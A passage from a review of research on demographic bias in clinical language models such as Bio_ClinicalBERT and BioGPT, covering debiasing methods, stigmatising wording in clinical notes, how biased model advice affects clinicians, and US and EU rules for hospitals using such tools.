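| | Men | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Length of stay, average error in days (lower is better) | Women | 4.62 | 4.56 |
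| | Men | 4.60 | 4.54 |

All four improvements were significant (p < 0.001) but small; 0.06 days is about an hour and a half. Agmon and colleagues also say that TeDi-BERT narrowed the gap between women and men, but in the published figures women were 0.02 behind men on both tasks before and after.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from women's inclusion in trials. TeDi-BERT was better than the ordinary model at filling blanks in the abstracts, with an average penalty of 2.65 against 3.29, so it may simply be a better language model. Giving more weight to older abstracts made both clinical predictions worse, which is some evidence that the dates matter. But newer abstracts also describe newer treatments and better-run trials, which could improve predictions for men as much as for women.

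Rebalancing the data gave mixed results. Women made up 44% of the patients in the training set. When Agmon and colleagues dropped men at random until the numbers were equal, predictions got worse for both sexes. Adding artificial records of women improved predictions of readmission but not of length of stay. Giving more weight to trials with more women had worked for an older kind of word embedding, but it did not work well for BERT.

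### Debiasing BioGPT

Xie and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have tried to debias BioGPT. They tested three methods on it and on other models:

- Dropout trains the model a little further, on Wikipedia, while randomly switching off parts of it.
- SentenceDebias finds the main directions in which biased associations appear in sentence embeddings, then subtracts them.
- Null-space projection works as described above, with classifiers that separate stereotypical sentences from non-stereotypical ones.

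The paper concludes that SentenceDebias worked best, reducing bias in 51 of 60 experiments. The results table is hard to interpret, however. The paper defines each figure as the score after debiasing minus the score before, but then dropout would have raised BioGPT's LGBTQ+ score on the sentence test from 88.74 to about 102, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. If a positive figure means an improvement instead, SentenceDebias succeeded 50 times, close to the stated 51, but some models would have improved by more than their entire original bias.

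SentenceDebias did best overall, and both readings give nearly the same result for it on BioGPT. It moved the SEAT scores closer to zero, from −0.684 to about −0.40 for race and from −0.310 to about −0.18 for LGBTQ+ people. But it changed the scores on the sentence test, where BioGPT had seemed most biased, by half a point or less.

Debiasing reduced accuracy only slightly. On PubMedQA, a 500-question test about research abstracts, BioGPT answered 81.0% of the questions correctly before SentenceDebias and 80.2% after, a difference of four questions. The largest drop was 3.5 percentage points, for BioBART with dropout on the same test.

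None of the tasks compared results for different groups of patients, so the experiment does not show whether debiasing makes a model fairer in use. The null-space classifiers were trained on the same style of sentence that the sentence test uses, so success on that test is less informative. The list of stereotypes includes sickle cell anaemia, so some of what the methods removed as bias may have been medical knowledge.

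### Concentrating on the hardest cases

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to even out the quality of a model's writing across groups. Their models wrote or summarised reports on chest X-rays from the hospital that produced MIMIC-III, and summarised research papers. Ordinary models matched the wording of the doctors' reports more closely for Black patients than for white patients, but usually identified the medical findings more accurately for white patients.

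In ordinary training, every example in a batch helps to adjust the model. Chen and colleagues used only the most difficult ones, where

difficulty = word-prediction penalty + ranking penalty

The ranking penalty applies when the model fails to rate a better draft of a report clearly above a worse one. It is included because a report can match most of the doctor's words and still leave out a finding such as an enlarged heart.

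The method reduced differences between groups by 35% on average, while accuracy usually changed by no more than 2%. It also worked on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Every experiment was repeated at least five times, which makes it less likely that the results came from a lucky run.

Although the paper describes its method as helping underserved groups, the method doesn't use patients' demographic information. It trains the model more on difficult cases, so it helps a group only if that group has more than its share of them. Some cases are difficult because the doctor's report contains a mistake or is oddly worded, and extra training on those could do harm.

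Their measure of disparity is also ambiguous. They define it in one place as the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, but their formula averages the differences between individual cases. Disparity under that formula would fall if the reports became more uniform in quality, even if the gap between groups stayed the same.

### Withholding identity from a prompted model

The easiest remedy for large models that follow written instructions is to tell them to ignore a person's demographics. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as those about loans and promotions. They assigned each person one of two genders and one of four races, then compared the model's answer with its answer when race and gender were removed. The table shows the average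 distance between the two answers in log-odds. A distance of 1.34 means that the odds of "yes" differed by a factor of 3.8.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, given in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

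Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. They reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they also shifted answers overall. For example, the first three all made Qwen more likely to answer "yes" regardless of group.

The successful method was to show each model the answer from a fresh copy of itself that had seen only the redacted case. Both models usually adopted that answer, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. But Christian and Mazor had redacted the cases themselves. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to consult a blinded copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and most of Qwen's requests to the copy still contained gendered pronouns.

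Clinical notes would be harder to redact than a loan application. Minot and colleagues' experiment with 20 deleted words shows that medical records contain many other clues to gender. A properly blinded model would also lack information it sometimes needs, such as a patient's sex when it assesses abdominal pain.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried to stop models from using race by changing their internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In each model, they found a feature that responded to "African American" in hospital notes and also to words about cocaine use and incarceration. When they strengthened this feature, the smaller model classified patients as at risk of becoming belligerent 51 percentage points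 more often and the larger one 80 points more often, but neither model's reasoning ever mentioned race.

Switching the feature off helped when the models made up patients. The share of Black patients in the smaller model's cocaine abuse cases fell from 88% to 46%, while a written instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. On more realistic tasks that used patients' notes, switching the feature off did not reliably reduce bias. Ahsan and Wallace also set no target for the made-up patients and counted a lower share of Black patients as better. But a lower share is not always more accurate for uterine fibroids, one of the conditions they tested, because fibroids are more common in Black women.

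### Who should decide what to remove

Whether to remove an association from a model depends on the model's task. Ahsan and Wallace want to remove the influence of race only where race is irrelevant. A model searching one woman's notes for evidence of fibroids should base its answer on those notes, not on how common fibroids are among Black women. The same association might help a model estimate her risk before anyone has examined her.

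Zhang and colleagues question whether it is ethical to use a "fairer" model that helps one group by making predictions worse for another, and say that healthcare providers would have to decide case by case. Researchers mostly leave such decisions to doctors, as Xie and colleagues do.

Doctors are the right people to judge whether sex affects the risk of a urinary infection, but they are less suited to judging alone whether hospital records are a fair guide, because their own missed diagnoses helped shape those records. How much accuracy one group should give up for another is a question of values, and the patients who would bear the extra errors should have a say.

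Minot and colleagues' method produces a list of words that anyone can read, so doctors and patients could agree to delete "husband" but keep "hypothyroidism". Adversarial training and null-space projection produce no such list, so the only way to find out what they have made worse is to measure the model's errors for each group of patients.

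## How bias in notes and models can affect patients

For bias in a clinical language model to harm a patient, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Staff write differently about patients from different groups.
2. The wording influences whoever reads the notes, whether a doctor or a model.
3. The model gives worse advice about one group, even if the notes don't name the group.
4. Clinicians follow the advice.
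5. Patients in that group get worse care as a result.

The evidence for the first step is fairly strong. Experiments support the next three steps, but most used invented patients or decisions. The best evidence for the last step comes from a system that was not a language model. No study appears to have followed one model through all five steps.

### How staff describe patients

Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 history and physical notes about 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre. Staff use these notes to record why a patient has come in, the patient's background and the treatment plan. The search covered 15 words and their variants, such as "refuse", "agitated" and "noncompliant". Because these words don't always describe a patient negatively (a "non-compliant balloon" is a piece of equipment), the researchers labelled 6,818 sentences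 by hand and trained a classifier to identify negative descriptions.

Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of white patients of having a negative description in their notes, with a 95% interval from 1.99 to 3.24. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If, hypothetically, 4% of white patients' notes contained a negative description, an odds ratio of 2.54 would mean that about 10% of similar Black patients' notes did. The comparison adjusted for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and several other differences. When Sun and colleagues excluded patients with delirium, substance use or psychiatric diagnoses, the odds ratio was 2.88.

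The odds differed by insurance and marital status as well as race. Medicaid patients had 2.66 times the odds of privately insured patients, and unmarried patients had 2.12 times the odds of married patients.

A negative description can be fair, since some patients do refuse treatment. Sun and colleagues had no independent record of patients' behavior to check the descriptions against. They point out that "noncompliant" can describe someone who cannot afford the medicine or has reason to distrust the hospital. But a model trained on the notes would learn the same association whether the patient was stubborn, poor or unfairly described.

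Opioid treatment may explain part of the pattern. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) compared negative descriptions of 18,326 patients. The odds of a negative description were 2.46 times as high for patients with sickle cell disease as for Black patients without it, but about the same as for patients with opioid use disorder. Wesevich and colleagues suggest that staff may be reacting more to opioid use than to race. Because sickle cell disease in the United States mostly affects Black people, the effect would still fall mainly on them.

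Estimates of how common stigmatising language is vary widely. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* found terms that cast doubt on the patient in 0.82% of 13 million notes. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatising language about diabetes, substance use or chronic pain in one in 40 admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a study with figures of 42.8% to 59.1%, depending on the type of note. These studies counted different things, so their figures are little help in judging whether one hospital is worse than another. The racial difference is more consistent, and *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* also found one in maternity notes.

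Copying text from one note to another could make a rare phrase more influential. Sun and colleagues cite a study that found staff typed only 18% of the text in hospital progress notes by hand and imported most of the rest from earlier documents. One doctor's remark about a difficult patient can therefore appear in many later notes, and a model trained on all of them would process it many times.

A model does not necessarily repeat the pattern found in notes. "Refused" was the most common of the words in the Chicago notes, yet in Soetan's test, Bio_ClinicalBERT was less likely to predict it for Black women than for white men.

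### What the wording does to doctors

Sun and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anna Goddu and colleagues, who gave 413 medical students and residents at one medical centre a note about an invented 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease. He had come to the emergency department in severe pain. Half, chosen at random, read a neutral version, and the others read one with stigmatising phrases taken from real records. In the neutral note the man "is not tolerating" his oxygen mask, and in the other he "refuses" it.

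Participants who read the stigmatising note had a worse opinion of the patient, with an average score of 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, against 25.1 for those who read the neutral note. The residents, about 180 of the participants, also chose his pain treatment. On a scale from 2 to 7, where higher numbers mean stronger treatment, they averaged 4.7 after the stigmatising note and 5.3 after the neutral one. Both differences had p-values below 0.001.

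Random assignment makes this good evidence that wording can change treatment. But the two notes differed in about 20 places, so a single "refuses" in an ordinary record would presumably have much less effect. The experiment also did not vary the patient's race. Inferring a racial difference in pain relief requires combining this result with Sun and colleagues' finding and assuming that the milder language in the notes they studied has a similar effect.

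A language model could contribute to this problem in two ways. A generative model that summarised records could repeat the stigmatising phrases or add its own, and the next doctor would read them. A classifier built on Bio_ClinicalBERT, which does not write summaries, would take the notes as input, and the wording might affect its output much as it affected the residents. Nobody appears to have run the sickle cell experiment on a clinical BERT model, though it would be fairly easy to do because the two versions of the note already exist.

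### Race in notes that don't mention it

Notes seldom state a patient's race, but a model could still be racially biased if it can infer race from the rest of the text. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether models can do this in *Write It Like You See It*. They used nursing notes about 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III and 29,807 patients from a New York hospital, all of whom had described themselves as Black or white. They deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", then trained several models to predict race from the remaining text.

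The best model had an AUC of 0.83 on the Boston notes and 0.78 on the New York ones, where 0.5 would be guessing. It combined two methods that work from word counts. The clues were of several kinds:

- Some were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma for Black patients.
- Some concerned religion or background, such as "baptist" in New York for Black patients and "kosher" for white ones.
- Words for skin changes, such as "reddened" and "bruising", pointed strongly to white patients. Bruises matter in any patient, so nurses may be missing them on darker skin.
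- Among married women in Boston, 64% of white patients' notes mentioned a husband, compared with 50% of Black patients' notes.

Deleting the 25 words most predictive of each race reduced the AUC for predicting race in Boston only to 0.73. Tone also affected the predictions of a fine-tuned SciBERT. In several cases, adding a phrase such as "loving and caring" about the family changed the predicted race from Black to white.

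Adam and colleagues then asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten of the redacted notes. They were right 54% of the time, and in about three-quarters of cases they called their answer a complete guess. Adam and colleagues conclude that doctors could not tell whether a model was relying on race.

However, the comparison with the model is unfair. The researchers chose four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would have scored about 50% on those ten. The physicians also saw single notes, while the best model was given all the nurses' notes from a patient's stay. The list of clues supports the conclusion better, because few doctors would suspect that "reddened" or "husband" was a proxy for race.

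### From hidden race to unequal treatment

Adam and colleagues tested whether knowing a patient's race, which does no harm by itself, could lead to unequal advice. They took real notes about 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults and added invented treatment decisions. They randomly assigned half the patients a condition that needed treatment, then simulated doctors who treated white patients with the condition more often than Black ones, for example 80% against 70%. They trained a simple model to predict the treatment from the redacted notes and whether each patient had the condition.

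The model's recommendations also favoured white patients, but by less than the decisions it was trained on. A gap of 10 percentage points in the training data produced a gap of 3 points in the recommendations, and a gap of 30 points produced one of nearly 10.

Imperfect guesses about race could explain the shrinkage. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients need treatment, doctors treat 50% of the Black patients and 80% of the white ones, and the notes allow a model to guess race correctly 80% of the time (all invented figures):

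| Model's guess | Black patients | White patients | Share treated in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80 | 20 | 56% |
| White | 20 | 80 | 74% |

The model learns to predict treatment for 56% of the patients who seem Black and 74% of those who seem white. Its average prediction is 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 74 = 59.6% for patients who are Black and 70.4% for patients who are white. The original gap of 30 points shrinks to about 11. If the model inferred race more accurately, it would reproduce more of the doctors' bias.

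In the simulation, the model was less biased than the doctors it learned from. Whether it would help or hurt depends on the doctors who use it, since it could introduce a gap at a hospital that had none.

This is good evidence that deleting racial words does not remove racial bias, but only moderate evidence about clinical models, because the treatment was hypothetical and the model used word counts. Adam and colleagues avoided clinical BERT models because some had already trained on the MIMIC-III notes. Zhang and colleagues found recall gaps with a clinical BERT, but their results do not show whether the model had inferred race from the wording.

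### Do clinicians follow biased advice?

A biased recommendation matters less if clinicians ignore it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people follow such recommendations, in an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line about a man having a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and sending the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was African-American or Caucasian, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

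Some participants got no advice, and the rest got advice from one of two versions of GPT-2. The researchers had deliberately trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice came as either a prescriptive recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a descriptive flag, which showed only that the model had marked the call for risk of violence.

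The table gives the odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio above 1 means participants called the police more often for African-American men than for Caucasian men, or for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Asterisks mark significant differences.

| Advice | Clinicians, African-American | Clinicians, Muslim | Others, African-American | Others, Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
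| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54* | 1.49* | 1.55* | 1.72* |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

If clinicians called the police for 30% of Caucasian men (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of African-American men. The clinicians' results were close to everyone else's, so clinical training did little to prevent this disparity.

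Adam and colleagues recommend descriptive flags because the biased ones produced no significant disparity, but the evidence for this is uneven. For clinicians' decisions about African-American men, the ratios of 1.54 and 1.12 have wide, overlapping intervals, and a rough calculation from them gives p = 0.25 for the difference between recommendations and flags. The difference is clearer for Muslim men (p = 0.03), and clearest in how far clinicians followed the biased model. A recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would call by 2.82, while a flag left the odds about the same (0.87).

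Flags may have been safe partly because people ignored them, but ignored flags also have no benefit. Participants without clinical training did not significantly follow even the unbiased flags. Clinicians did follow the unbiased flags to some extent, with an odds ratio of 1.57. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians stopped believing its flags. If so, clinicians might be more likely to follow a model with a subtler bias.

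The experiment is the best evidence for this step, but it used short written cases, and sending the police is not a typical medical decision. Participants showed no bias without the model's advice, but this may be because the summaries stated each man's race openly, which could have put them on their guard. The researchers also deliberately built the bias in, using 2,000 short example sentences, so the results show how people respond to a badly biased model rather than how biased a hospital's model is likely to be.

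### A system that did disadvantage patients

The clearest case of bias in a system already in use involves an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It was not a language model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

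The bias arose because the algorithm predicted future healthcare costs and treated them as a measure of illness. Less money is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than other patients who were equally sick. According to *Write It Like You See It*, the algorithm did not use race as an input.

A hospital could make the same mistake with Bio_ClinicalBERT by fine-tuning it to predict costs or future visits and then treating the result as a measure of need. Neither word association tests nor recall gaps measured against the same labels would reveal the mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by looking at separate signs of illness.

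The case shows that biased predictions can deprive many patients of help. It is not evidence of how often language models do this, and the published figures measure who got extra help rather than whose health suffered.

### Harm from clinical BERT models and BioGPT

No one appears to have documented a case in which demographic bias in a clinical BERT model or BioGPT harmed a patient. Suenghataiphorn and colleagues looked for research on deployment bias, which arises once a model is in use, but none of the 38 studies in their review assessed it directly.

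This is weak evidence that no harm has occurred, because such harm would be hard to notice. If a model failed to flag a patient's pneumonia, the record would show only a late diagnosis. To connect the delay to the model, a hospital would have to store every prediction, record whether staff acted on it and compare outcomes across patient groups. Developers may not have checked either. Omar and colleagues cite a survey of AI decision support tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), none of which included an analysis of fairness across patient groups.

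For BioGPT, there is also a simpler explanation, since there is no sign that hospitals use it to make decisions about patients.

### What US law requires of a hospital

The most relevant US rule comes under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. DLA Piper, a law firm, explains that this includes any provider that takes Medicare payments (DLA Piper (2024) calls these "covered entities", as the rule does). *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, the 2024 rule, applies the ban to any tool that supports clinical decisions, whether or not it is automated. It also gives hospitals two continuing duties:

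- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability".
- For each such tool, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

If a hospital fine-tunes Bio_ClinicalBERT to predict which patients are likely to die, and doctors use the predictions to decide on care, the rule applies. The rule probably does not apply if the hospital uses a similar model only to assign billing codes, because automated coding unrelated to clinical decisions is exempt, according to the National Law Review.

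It is less clear whether the two duties cover a model that reads only notes. Zhang and colleagues gave their classifier the patient's age as a separate number, which clearly counts as an input variable. But the rule's definitions do not settle whether an age or sex mentioned in a note also counts, let alone a race that the model infers from words like "reddened". DLA Piper noted in 2024 that the rule did not directly address implicit bias. The general ban on discrimination applies whatever the tool's inputs are.

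The civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) suggested examples of reasonable efforts in a January 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. A hospital could ask vendors which variables a tool uses, or test whether its output varies with the patient's race, sex or age. To reduce the risk of discrimination, it could audit the tool in real use, let staff override it and tell patients about it. None of these steps is compulsory. The office expects more from a large hospital than from a small practice, and says using race may attract more scrutiny than using age, which more often has a medical purpose.

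To test whether the mortality model's predictions vary with race, the hospital would need to change the race stated in a note and check whether the prediction changes. Ideally, it would compare that change with the change caused by paraphrasing the note. This counterfactual test would miss the effect of any race the model infers from the rest of the note, so the hospital would also need to compare the model's errors across groups of real patients.

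### Weaker enforcement and less information

The two duties have been in force since May 1, 2025, but it is uncertain how strictly HHS will enforce them. The American College of Radiology said in 2025 that the department's intentions had become less clear after it reorganised and removed several online compliance guides.

In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The rest of the rule stands (Federal Register, 2026), and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, age, disability and other aspects of sex discrimination. The department can no longer use the cancelled provisions against a hospital whose model underestimates transgender patients' risks, a problem van Aken and colleagues worried their own model might have.

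A later change may matter more for race. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new HHS rule under which the department will no longer treat disparate impact as discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a policy unintentionally leaves one group worse off, and most bias in a clinical model would arise this way. Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so the change could make it harder to act against a hospital whose model misses more illness in Black patients. The duties to identify and reduce risk do not mention intent, and it remains unclear how the two rules fit together.

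Hospitals are also losing a source of information about predictive tools. From January 2025, certified health record software that offered such a tool had to show users 31 facts about it, including its training data, performance and known risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that HHS finalised a rule on October 26, 2026 that drops this requirement. A hospital that wants to know whether a vendor's product contains Bio_ClinicalBERT, or how it performs for Black patients, may now have to make disclosure a condition of purchase.

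### The FDA and the European Union

The HHS civil rights office regulates how hospitals use a tool, while the FDA regulates the tool itself if it counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians can fall outside that category if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and it meets certain other conditions. A classifier that turns a note into 768 numbers and then a risk score does not obviously allow that review. A hospital considering such a model should find out whether it needs FDA clearance and, if the model has it, for what use. Clearance would not remove the hospital's duties under section 1557.

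FDA policy on generative models is still developing. Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, reports that in August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on the models' risks and potential benefits for patient care. The agency is seeking comments on the paper, which creates no new duties for hospitals.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, but the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, so hospitals do not have to meet them yet. The Act counts some medical AI as high-risk, including systems that triage emergency patients. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. Hospitals that use such systems will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee them and monitor how they work. A hospital that fine-tuned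 Bio_ClinicalBERT for its own emergency department might count as a developer and have to meet both sets of duties.
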